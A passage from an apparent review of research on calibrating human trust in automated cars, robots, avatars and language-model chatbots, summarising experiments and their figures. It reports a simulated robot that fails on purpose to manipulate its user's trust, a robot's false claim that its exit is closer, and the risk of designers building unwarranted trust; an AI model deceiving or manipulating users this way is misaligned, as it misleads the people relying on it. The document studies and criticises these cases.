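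Speed also gave people a reason to choose automatic inspection, regardless of trust. The researchers expected an automatic inspection to take ten seconds, a manual one 15, and the trip to the next checkpoint another ten. At that pace, anyone who wanted to finish all 22 checkpoints in time could inspect at most 14 by hand. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that people may prefer automation for its speed or lower workload, and suggest multiplying H by a factor γ that is below 1 when people have such reasons. With H at 86% and D at 50%, the program would stop treating automatic choices as over-trust if γ were below about 0.58. Choosing γ would be hard, because setting it too low would make the program miss real over-trust.

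### Adaptive cues on the road

Every group in the drone experiment had the permanent indicator, so the experiment shows what cues add to it but not how they work alone. The results also conflict with those of the snow experiment, where drivers did respond to a permanent display. Okamura and Yamada suggest that their participants saw the indicator change but did not understand what this meant for their choices, and might have learned it in a longer session. A cue that appears right after a poor choice makes the connection clearer.

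Adaptive cues also require attention only when the program detects a problem, while a permanent display needs regular glances throughout the journey. But adaptive cues can come too late. The drone program waited for two poor choices within three checkpoints, which is acceptable for potholes. A driver entering thick fog may crash after one poor choice, and a display that showed falling confidence could have prepared her before she made it.

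The program also has to determine whether the person or the machine is currently better at the task. Okamura and Yamada controlled the weather in their experiment, so they could decide which was better. A real car would have to estimate its own reliability from its sensors, and the driver's from the task and conditions or from practice runs. Okamura and Yamada suggest that a touch sensor on the steering wheel could show whether the driver intends to rely on the car.

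Although Okamura and Yamada defined under-trust, they tested only over-trust. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2020) addressed both in conditionally automated driving. Their system estimated drivers' trust from their behaviour, as other researchers have tried to do with robots, then encouraged drivers who trusted the car too little and warned those who trusted it too much. Trust moved in the intended direction in both cases, and the average time for which it was miscalibrated fell by about 40%.

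Such a system has to estimate trust from glances and reaction times, which are ambiguous evidence. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) applies set-based estimation to drivers in conditionally automated cars. Methods of this type calculate the range of values that fit the observations instead of a single best guess. A car could then hold back its messages when the range is too wide to tell over-trust from under-trust. This would be particularly useful for messages that encourage trust, because a driver who keeps checking the road may have noticed something the car's sensors missed.

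## Experiments with robots

A robot acts in the same space as its user, so its mistakes can break things and hurt people. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2019) points out that robots have injured and killed people. Users can also see many of a robot's mistakes as they happen, such as a wrong turn or a dropped glass, while a wrong diagnosis may take months to be discovered. That should make robots easier to judge than most decision aids.

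Researchers can't let a robot hurt anyone, so they study minor or staged failures. Morales, Carter and colleagues write in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* that researchers know little about how people react when a robot actually damages property or injures someone. Several of the best-known experiments used robots that existed only on a screen.

### What predicts trust in a robot

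In a 2011 meta-analysis, Hancock and colleagues found that trust depended most on the robot itself, above all on its performance. The environment mattered moderately, and they found little evidence that the user's characteristics mattered. When they updated the analysis in 2021 with more studies, they found significant predictors of trust relating to the robot, the environment and the user. Kaplan and colleagues' meta-analysis of trust in AI had similar results, with reliability and human-like features among the significant predictors.

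These analyses explain why people trust some robots more than others, but they can't show whether that trust was calibrated. If trust rises with reliability, people are responding to how well the robot works, though they may still expect far too much of every robot. The result for human-like features is more worrying, because a friendly face can raise trust without making the robot better at its job. To study calibration, researchers have to vary what a robot can do and measure whether people's trust changes to match.

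### Signalling trust during a task

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, studied operators who ran a robot in a search-and-rescue task and could switch between levels of autonomy. Drops in the robot's reliability affected the operators' trust, when and how often they switched levels, and how well they thought they had performed. But their trust was tied more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance, so an operator who did well despite a poor robot might trust it too much.

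In Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues' *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), operators signalled changes in their trust as they worked, because a rating at the end can miss these changes. Early drops in the robot's reliability lowered trust far more than later ones.

Part of that difference may come from how researchers score a run. Desai proposed using the area under the trust curve, which adds up a person's trust over the whole session. Suppose an operator signals her trust ten times, and one fault lowers it by three points for the rest of the session. If the fault comes just before her second signal, her total falls by 27 points, but if it comes just before her eighth, the same drop in trust lowers the total by only nine. Early faults may also deserve more weight, since the operator has seen no good performance to set against them.

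According to the project's report on Grantome, a database of research grants, feedback on the robot's status raised trust but also workload. Operators also trusted the robot more when they were less aware of what was going on around it, so their trust was unlikely to be well calibrated.

### A staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports a well-known experiment by Robinette and colleagues, which tested whether people would follow an unreliable robot out of a building during a simulated fire. The researchers asked participants to follow a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room, fill in a survey and read an article, but didn't mention an emergency. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which led 13 people straight to the room and took another 13 on a detour.

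In Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the experimenters then closed the door and filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs, pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although they could also have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

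The researchers then tested 16 more people with robots that performed worse. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For six others, the robot spent the emergency pointing to a dark room blocked by furniture. Most of those six still didn't leave the way they had come in. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports Robinette's totals for all 42 participants: 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three took the marked exit. News reports that everyone followed the robot are therefore right only about the main experiment.

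The robot clearly had a strong influence, because people usually leave a building by the door they came in through. It's less clear that participants trusted it too much. In the main experiment the robot pointed to a real exit, and a robot that has trouble finding a meeting room might still be able to direct people to an exit.

Other explanations have little to do with the robot's competence. Georgia Tech's researchers suggested that it had become an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists others from the paper. Participants may have known they were safe, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The last is quite plausible, since an experimenter had told them to follow the same robot a few minutes earlier.

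*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger itself raises trust, partly because frightened people like to hand over responsibility. But Wagner, one of the researchers, reports in his slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that participants rated the emergency as not very realistic. He adds that they focused on the robot and that few noticed the exit sign, which would mean that most of them never chose the robot over the sign.

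Wagner also describes a study by Booth and colleagues (2017) in which students couldn't be deferring to an experimenter, because they didn't know they were in an experiment. A robot asked them to let it through a secure door, and 80% did so when it gave an excuse. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, but 13 of them had still let it in. People can evidently be too obliging to robots outside the laboratory, though holding a door open is a habit that is easy to exploit.

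Later evacuation experiments found similar obedience. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 people, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. In a similar procedure in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), an experimenter introduced the robot and said it would guide the participant. The robot then led people to the right room, which gave them a reason to trust it.

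However, when people in the simulation in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) had to choose between following the robot and joining others who were running towards another exit, most joined the others. None of these studies compared the robot with a plain illuminated arrow, a comparison that would show how much of the robot's influence came from being a robot.

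### Robots that explain their decisions

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested whether explanations help people judge a robot's advice. The 140 online participants worked with a simulated robot on three missions, each with eight buildings to search. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start again.

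One version of the robot was always right, while another had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. Some participants heard only the robot's verdict, others also heard how confident it was, and others heard what each sensor had detected.

| | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the faulty robot's ability, out of 7 | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
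| Faulty robot's advice followed | 74% | 85% | 82% |
| Correct decisions with the faulty robot | 72% | 92% | 87% |
| Missions completed with the faulty robot | 52% | 97% | 94% |
| Trust in the perfect robot's ability, out of 7 | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |

Explanations made no significant difference with the perfect robot. With the faulty one, they greatly improved decisions and helped people tell good advice from bad. The faulty robot was wrong in 16.7% of its advice. If that share was the same in every group, people who heard only the verdict followed about 78% of the correct advice and rejected about 43% of the wrong advice. These figures rose to about 96% and 72% among people who also heard how confident the robot was.

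This result is much better than confidence scores produced in most experiments with decision aids, but the conditions were favourable. When the camera failed, its readings often conflicted with those of the other sensors, so the robot's confidence fell when it was wrong. Participants who doubted the robot could also simply put on the gear.

Among people who heard only the robot's verdict, trust in the perfect robot was about two points higher than in the faulty one. Among people who also heard its confidence, the gap almost vanished. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. That's reasonable, since a robot that tells people how uncertain it is deserves more trust than an equally faulty one that doesn't. Comparing the trust ratings only with the robot's accuracy misses this difference, which makes calibration seem to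 get worse.

Participants who heard the robot's confidence also said they understood how it made decisions, although a percentage doesn't explain that. They couldn't have known that the camera was broken. Nayyar (2020) warns that explanations could also slow an evacuation in a real emergency, and notes that emergency workers are trained to avoid conversation for this reason.

### Predicting trust from successes and failures

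A robot that could estimate its user's trust might notice when it was too high or too low. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, estimate it from the robot's record. Their model keeps two running totals, a for good experiences and b for bad ones, and predicts that

trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds s to a, and each failure adds f to b. The values of s, f and the starting totals differ from person to person. For most people f is larger than s, so a failure usually moves trust more than a success does.

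Someone who starts with a = 100 and b = 50, with s = 20 and f = 50, has a trust of 0.67. A success raises it to 120/170, or 0.71, and a failure then lowers it to 120/220, or 0.55. She needs six successes in a row to get back to 0.71.

If the robot's reliability r stays constant, trust eventually settles at

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

This user's trust in a robot that is right 80% of the time would settle at 16/26, or about 0.62. Her trust would settle at 0.78 with a 90% reliable robot and at 0.48 with a 70% reliable one. If these numbers were her estimates of reliability, she would under-trust all three robots however long she worked with them. Only a person with s equal to f would end up calibrated. But a trust rating is not quite an estimate of reliability, so we can't conclude from the model that real users end up this way.

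Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials, rating their trust after each one. For each person, the model learned typical values from the other 38 and was then given that person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model. Guo and Yang didn't compare it with repeating the last rating, which might also do well once trust has settled. The model didn't fit some participants at all. Some people's trust swung widely, and four people almost always reported very low trust.

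In the model, trust also changes more slowly as the user gains experience. After 100 tasks with the 80% reliable robot, the user in the example would lose only one point of trust after a failure, compared with 16 points early on. That fits Desai and colleagues' finding about early drops. But if the robot then broke completely, it would have to fail 55 times in a row before her trust halved. Real users would presumably react much sooner. Guo and Yang assume that the robot's ability never changes, so their model is least suited to cases where it does, which are also the cases where over-trust is most dangerous.

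Other researchers have extended this approach to teams of several people and robots. In their model, *TIP* (2023), people also adjust their trust when teammates report theirs. *Human-Robot Trust in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (2022) reports that a model predicting when people would take a robot's advice became less accurate after the robot made mistakes.

### A robot that plans around its user's trust

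Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that uses its estimate of a person's trust to decide what to do next. A robot arm clears three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for something, the person can let it continue or step in. The team earns 1 point when the robot clears a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass, but nothing when the person steps in. It loses 4 points if the robot drops the can and 9 if it drops the glass.

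The robot can't observe trust, so it treats trust as a hidden quantity from 1 to 7. After each attempt,

new trust = α × old trust + β

plus some random variation, where α and β depend on what happened. To take invented values, let them be 0.8 and 1.4 after a success, and 0.6 and 0.4 after a failure. A success then raises trust from 4 to 4.6, and a failure lowers it from 4 to 2.8. From 6, a failure lowers it to 4, a bigger fall. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in their data too.

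Trust affects b, the chance of success that the person expects. The probability that she lets the robot continue is

1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = b × gain + (1 − b) × loss

For the glass, someone who expects the robot to succeed 90% of the time has x = 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 and lets it continue 86% of the time, while someone who expects success 60% of the time has x = −1.8 and lets it continue 14% of the time. The robot can therefore use a person's choice to estimate their trust. If it initially assigned equal probability to these two levels of trust and the person stepped in, it would raise the probability of the lower level to 86%.

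The robot then looks for the sequence of actions with the highest expected score. When it could handle every object, the best plan was to start with the bottles, where little was at stake, and leave the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored trust and started with the glass. Participants with the planning robot stepped in for the glass 31% less often among the 201 people who watched videos, and 71% less often among the 20 who worked with a real robot arm. They also scored significantly more points in both settings.

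The robot never failed in these experiments, so every intervention was a mistake, and anything that discouraged people from intervening would have helped. Average trust didn't differ significantly between the two robots. The experiments show that a robot can reduce under-reliance by choosing a good order of tasks, but they don't test whether it can correct over-trust.

Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that drops a glass 90% of the time. The robot first reaches for a can to see whether the person steps in. If she doesn't, it infers that she trusts it too much and deliberately fails with some bottles so that she will take the glass herself. They tested this plan only in simulation, not with people. Over 10,000 runs, it lost 1.36 points on average, compared with 1.65 for a plan that maximised trust.

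### Should a robot manage its user's trust?

A robot affects people's trust whatever it does, and the one that started with the glass did so without taking trust into account. The case for planning around trust is that designers might as well make this influence useful. Ayanna Howard, who worked on the evacuation study, said that designers should make robots "mitigate that trust when trust is detrimental to the human".

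Failing on purpose is a bad way for a robot to calibrate trust. The person wrongly concludes that the robot can't pick up bottles. Her trust may become more accurate for the glass but becomes less accurate for the bottles. Chen and colleagues' model can't represent this damage because it uses a single number for trust in the whole robot, a limitation they acknowledge. And if users discovered that robots sometimes fail on purpose, they could no longer learn much from a robot's failures. A robot that expects to drop the glass could leave it on the table instead.

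A planning robot also works toward whatever goal its designers set. Chen and colleagues chose the points by hand. A manufacturer that cared more about how often people used its robots than about broken glasses could use the same method to build unwarranted trust in them.

A more honest approach is for the machine to signal when it needs help. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested this with image classifiers instead of robots. Both classifiers were right 80% of the time, but one was much better at detecting its own errors. In the first round, which had eight participants, trust in that classifier was about 34% higher. As with Wang and colleagues' robot, the extra trust was probably deserved.

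Even this system could respond badly to over-trust. It prompted users for help when its confidence fell below a threshold, and it lowered that threshold by five points whenever a user ignored a request. Users who ignored requests because they over-trusted the classifier would therefore receive fewer of them.

### Apologies, denials and promises

Before the staged fire, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested in a virtual office whether a robot could win back users' trust after a mistake (*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, 2015). A robot led online participants to a meeting room, then an alarm sounded and they had 30 seconds to get out. In the emergency, 71% followed the robot if it had gone straight to the room, but only 24% did if it had taken a detour. In the staged fire, which took place in a physical building, a detour made no difference.

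After the detour, some participants saw the robot apologise or promise to be a better guide. Neither message significantly increased the share of participants who followed the robot when it appeared right after the mistake, but both did when they appeared during the emergency, raising the share close to that for a robot that had made no mistake. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so people were responding to more than a flashing screen.

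The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies. The late promise did significantly better than the early one, but the early and late apologies didn't differ significantly. The researchers also excluded people who couldn't remember the robot's message. This left only attentive people in the groups that saw messages, which may have exaggerated the messages' effect.

Another message, "This exit is closer," worked just as well, although it was false. The robot's exit and the marked exit were about equally far away, but people followed the robot without checking. The message restored their willingness to follow the robot without giving them any new evidence that it was competent. A promise doesn't provide such evidence either, unless something about the robot has changed.

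Explanations may give people a better reason to trust a robot again. Wagner's slides include an apology in which the robot says it had trouble seeing the room but has fixed its camera. If that's true, the old mistake is weaker evidence of how the robot will perform now, and higher trust is justified. A false explanation is worse than a plain apology because it discourages people from watching for the same fault.

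Results on apologies conflict. Robinette and colleagues cite an experiment on trust between people in which an apology without a promise had no effect, yet their robot's late apology worked. Repeated mistakes make trust harder to repair. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot that kept making mistakes. None of them fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denials worked worst. This is fairly good for calibration, since a robot that keeps failing shouldn't be able to regain trust just by what it says.

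In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), robots used facial expressions and sounds after making errors in construction-style tasks. Trust rose quickly after successes and fell sharply after failures. The expressions restored most of the lost trust when the robot delivered materials, but only part of it when the robot gathered information. The expressions presumably didn't change how well the robot could do the task, so the recovery doesn't show better calibration.

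How a robot fails may matter as much as what it says afterwards. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) examines whether a robot's failures are consistent and whether it is aware of them. Both could help users calibrate their trust, because people can learn to work around a robot that always drops glasses, and a robot that recognises its own failures can warn them. The study of facial expressions also recommends changing the robot's behaviour after repeated errors, by having it check its work, ask a person to confirm its actions or fall back on a safer method.

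## Experiments with avatars and human-like agents

Designers can use the same avatar to present advice from a good system or a bad one, so a human look could bring people's trust closer to the level justified by the system's quality or simply raise it.

In experiments, avatars let researchers give everyone identical advice and vary only who seems to be giving it. If people trust one adviser more than another, at least one group must be miscalibrated, because the advisers are equally good. But researchers can't tell which group from the difference alone. A friendly face might correct under-trust in one system and cause over-trust in another.

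### Slower to lose trust

The best-known experiments test how people's trust changes as an adviser becomes less accurate. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human agent. The advice was perfect at first, then right 67% of the time, then 50%, and finally always wrong. Trust held up better when the adviser was more human-like, an effect de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience, and greater uncertainty made the effect stronger. The differences between the agents largely disappeared when they also used human-like behaviour to repair trust, so a computer that behaves this way may keep people's trust equally well without a human-like appearance.

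Whether resilience improves calibration depends on how people would have reacted to a plain computer, as these invented figures show. Trust again means the percentage of advice that a person expects to be correct.

| Advice that is actually correct | Trust in the computer | Trust in the avatar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95 | 95 |
| 67% | 45 | 65 |
| 50% | 30 | 50 |
| 0% | 5 | 30 |

The computer's users overreact to its early mistakes, so the avatar's users are better calibrated in the middle two stages. Averaged over all four stages, trust in the avatar is off by 9 points and trust in the computer by 13. But once the advice is always wrong, any trust is too much, and the avatar's users over-trust it by 30 points.

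Reviewers disagree about what experiments with human-like agents show. *Virtual carers for the elderly*, a review of the ethics of on-screen carers, reports that de Visser and colleagues found more "appropriate compliance" with more human-like agents. That could be true in some cases, where people would otherwise reject too much good advice. But the main finding of their paper, *Almost Human*, is that trust broke down less with these agents, which doesn't show that trust matched reliability better. The safer interpretation is that human-likeness slows the loss of trust, which can be helpful or harmful.

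INSEAD Knowledge's *Could more human AI undermine trust* argues that human-likeness should make trust more fragile, because people feel more betrayed when a system fails them if it seems to act on its own intentions. A face doesn't necessarily make a system seem to have intentions, so both effects could exist.

The resilience result has not replicated well. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and made a final choice. The agents were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their reliability fell from 100% to zero in four steps. Trust declined differently across the agents, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

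This replication doesn't settle the matter. Every participant worked with all four agents at all four levels of reliability, so there were about six words for each combination. People who had watched one agent become less reliable might also have expected the next one to do the same, whatever it looked like.

### Liking an adviser and taking its advice

Human-likeness affects what people say about an adviser more consistently than it affects what they do. Kulms and Kopp (2019), in *More human-likeness, more trust?*, compared a computer, a virtual character and a human agent in a cooperative task. Participants reported more trust in the more human-like agents even when the advice was equally good, but how often they took advice depended only on its quality. The human look therefore caused miscalibration in reported trust but not in behaviour.

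In a target-detection experiment, Jensen and colleagues (2020) gave an automated aid either a machine-like or a human-like style of communication. The human-like style made the aid seem more benevolent but did not make people rely on it more.

One possible explanation is that the questionnaires measure warmth. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) distinguishes cognitive trust, a judgement of an agent's ability and reliability, from affective trust, which comes from warmth and emotional bonds. Someone can feel warmly towards an avatar and still notice when its answers are wrong.

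Older studies also suggest that human-like faces have little effect on behaviour. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) cites a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies published between 1996 and 2005. Adding a human-like face explained about 2% of the variation in people's ratings and about 2% in their behaviour. More realistic faces improved ratings slightly but made no difference to behaviour. Yee and colleagues worried that even these effects might come from participants trying to please the experimenters.

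People sometimes rate human-like agents more highly but comply more with less human-like ones. In an experiment by Lee and Nass, described in the review *Mobile Health Interventions*, participants saw the opinions of fictional people presented as plain text, with a stick figure or by a fully animated character. They rated the animated character as the most trustworthy and competent, but conformed most to the opinions in plain text. More recently, Georgia Tech described four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which people rated human-like AI more highly but complied more with AI that sounded robotic. More compliance is better only if the advice is good, so these results don't show that a robotic voice calibrates trust better.

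Some studies do find effects on reliance. *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak and colleagues, 2012) tested a medical app with and without a photograph of a young female doctor. Carter and colleagues report that younger participants trusted and relied on the app more when it had the photograph, but older participants did not. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, which measured trust by the recommendations people accepted, also found an advantage for human-like agents, but only 31 people took part.

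In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, with advice from a robot. People trusted the most human-like virtual robot modestly more than the least human-like one. But they reversed their decision in most cases when the robot disagreed with them, whichever version they saw, even though its disagreement was random. Making the robot look more like a machine would have done little to correct this over-trust.

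Showing each participant several designs can also make an agent's appearance seem more important than it is. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, 80 people rated medical chat agents with three levels of human-likeness, with and without empathic replies. Appearance had a very large effect on rated trust (partial eta squared = 0.90), accounting for 90% of the variation that remained after setting aside the other effects in the analysis. Empathic replies also raised trust, with the largest increase for the most human-like agents. But every participant saw every version, which invites comparisons that a patient using a single app could not make.

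Human-likeness is also hard to separate from other qualities. *Mobile Health Interventions* notes that some researchers did not control for how attractive their agents were, or compared a talking character with written text, which changed the medium as well as the human-likeness.

### Why a face is a poor guide to reliability

Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish warranted from unwarranted ways of calibrating trust. Trust based on an agent's face is unwarranted, like trust based on an app's polished look, because neither shows how reliable the system is.

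A face could still bring average trust to the right level. Suppose people expect an aid to be right 60% of the time when it is right 80% of the time, and a friendly avatar raises their expectation to 80%. Their trust is now well calibrated, but only while the aid's accuracy stays at 80%. Adding the same avatar to an aid that was right 60% of the time would move users from accurate trust to over-trust. The avatar also doesn't help users decide which advice to reject.

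In *Brains or Beauty*, a virtual agent's attractiveness affected how trustworthy and accurate people thought it was more than its reliability did. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* tested a financial decision aid on 1,256 people and found that human-like design indirectly lowered the risk they perceived. A customer who sees less risk in an investment for this reason may be worse off, even if she never consciously decides to trust the avatar more.

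Carter and colleagues expect such effects to fade as people see how a system performs. They cite a study in which novices trusted robots with human-like head movements more than robots without them, until the novices understood what the robots could do. This fits de Visser and colleagues' finding that human-likeness matters more under uncertainty. If the effects do fade this way, faces would be riskiest where users rarely learn whether the advice was right, as with much medical and financial advice.

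### A voice that signals mistakes

An avatar's human features could also convey how reliable its system is. People raise the pitch of their voice at the end of a sentence when they are unsure, and listeners usually understand this without training. If an avatar did the same whenever its system was likely to be wrong, trust based on the way it spoke could be warranted.

Carter and colleagues tested this with 98 undergraduates and analyzed data from 93. Participants looked through a simulated submarine periscope at 96 ships and identified each ship's type and heading. An aid called SAM gave spoken advice, which was right exactly half the time. Participants could accept it or enter their own answer, and they learned immediately whether they had been right.

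Some participants saw SAM as a humanoid robot, and others saw only a camera lens. SAM spoke in one of three voices: a monotone, one that rose and fell at random, or one that fell when the information was right and rose when it was wrong. Participants given the third voice practised telling the rise from the fall beforehand.

To measure calibration, the researchers used d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

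Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who can't tell correct advice from wrong advice scores 0. Someone who accepts 85% of the correct advice and 15% of the wrong advice scores about 2.1, and someone who accepts 99% of the correct advice and 1% of the wrong advice scores about 4.7.

| | Monotone | Random rise and fall | Rise marks mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
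| Trust rating | 4.55 | 4.90 | 5.39 |
| d′ | 2.06 | 2.16 | 4.54 |
| Confidence in accepted advice, out of 7 | 4.99 | 4.97 | 5.79 |

People rated both varying voices as more human-like than the monotone, but only the informative one improved their decisions. Higher trust ratings correlated with better calibration among people who heard the informative voice (a correlation of 0.57), but not among those who heard the random one.

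SAM's face made no difference to trust ratings or d′. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants rated the robot and the lens as equally human-like. The robot seemed more human only in a follow-up survey, in which 17 other people saw both pictures. Both versions also had a man's name and a human voice, so the experiment did not compare a human-like aid with one that had no human features.

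The voice had an unrealistic advantage because its pitch rose for every mistake and never for a correct answer. It also indicated whether the ship's type or heading was wrong. There were only two types of ship, so listeners who heard "warship" with a rising pitch could infer that the ship was a merchant vessel. A real system can only estimate when it is wrong, and an avatar that sounded sure of a wrong answer might be more persuasive than a number on a screen.

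Participants could also have judged all of SAM's advice correctly from the picture alone, if they had worked out the rule. SAM was always right in clear weather and always wrong in fog. The reliability figures for near and distant ships imply that, in haze, it was always right about near ships and always wrong about distant ones. A person who accepted all the advice in clear weather, rejected it all in fog and chose at random in haze would score about 1.9, close to the scores of people who heard the uninformative voices. The informative voice may have helped mainly by sparing people from having to learn the rule for haze.

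The experiment doesn't show that a human voice is a better way to give warnings, because none of the groups got the same warnings as text or a coloured light. Under Carter and colleagues' theory, any medium would help if it let people predict errors. They suggest that human signals may be easier to understand, and cite a driving study in which a cartoon figure shrugged when the car was uncertain. Drivers with the figure trusted the car more, calibrated their trust better and responded faster. But in Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, a cartoon with expressive eyes changed people's choices less than a plain written message did.

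### Still a small field

Few researchers have studied how human-likeness affects calibration. The systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* identified only five studies of human-like qualities, with an average of 197 participants. Several found no effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions. For example, giving an agent a voice that did not match its appearance did not change trusting behaviour. In the one study of long-term users, people who saw their voice assistant as more human-like trusted its integrity more. That may be because trusting an assistant makes it seem more human.

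Work from 2025 and 2026 has used larger samples and new kinds of agent, but much of it still measures ratings without varying the quality of the advice. Haresamudram's thesis *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens* (2025) concludes from studies using videos that people may base their trust more on an agent's performance than on its human-like looks or behaviour. Kellij (2025) varied both a chatbot's human-like language and what it told people about its reliability, and found that neither significantly changed trust. People trusted the chatbot more if they thought it was intelligent or lively, or if they already tended to trust AI.

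## Experiments with chatbots

Chatbots built on large language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next, answer almost any question in free-form prose, so they have no single reliability figure to compare users' trust with. They also write about as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, and users often don't find out whether an answer was correct.

Before 2022, research on conversational interfaces often involved voice assistants and scripted chatbots, such as the healthcare chatbots in Nadarzynski and colleagues' 2019 study. A designer could check a scripted chatbot's replies in advance, which nobody can do for a language model.

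Experimenters now either collect a model's real answers to fixed questions and check each one, or instruct a model to give wrong answers. Real answers show how well people judge a particular model, so the results may change when a better model replaces it. Deliberately wrong answers show how people respond to an error, but not how often they would encounter one.

### What readers infer from the prose

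When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. These probabilities are a rough measure of the model's confidence, but users don't normally see them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared them with the estimates of people who could read only the model's written answer.

In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, getting 55% and 50% right, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions, getting 63% right. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard.

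People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. To measure the error, the researchers sorted people's estimates into bands and compared the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. For example, if people gave 60 answers a 90% chance of being right and 40 answers a 70% chance, but 60% of the first group and 45% of the second were right, the error would be 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 25 = 28 percentage points. With GPT-3.5, the actual error was about 29 points, whether or not people thought they knew the subject well.

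People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC measures this ability as the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

| | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
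| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

In the second experiment, another 179 people read answers that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations of about 100 words and 0.57 for bare statements of about nine words. Their confidence was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure".

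Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched the model's confidence by keeping only the estimates where the two happened to match, such as those for low-confidence answers that began with "I am not sure". In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. With such a chatbot, people might learn to rely on the wording more, or stop noticing it.

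The matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income experiment with confidence scores, knowing that an answer is doubtful does little to help people who don't have a better answer.

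How far people over-trust a model depends on its error rate, so the same level of trust in a much more accurate model might be too low. The effect of length comes from readers, so it may well persist with more accurate models.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the prose sounds more certain than the model's confidence warrants because developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. Another possibility they raise is that a model generates text that fits the answer it has already written. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, had also found that language models systematically fail to represent their uncertainty.

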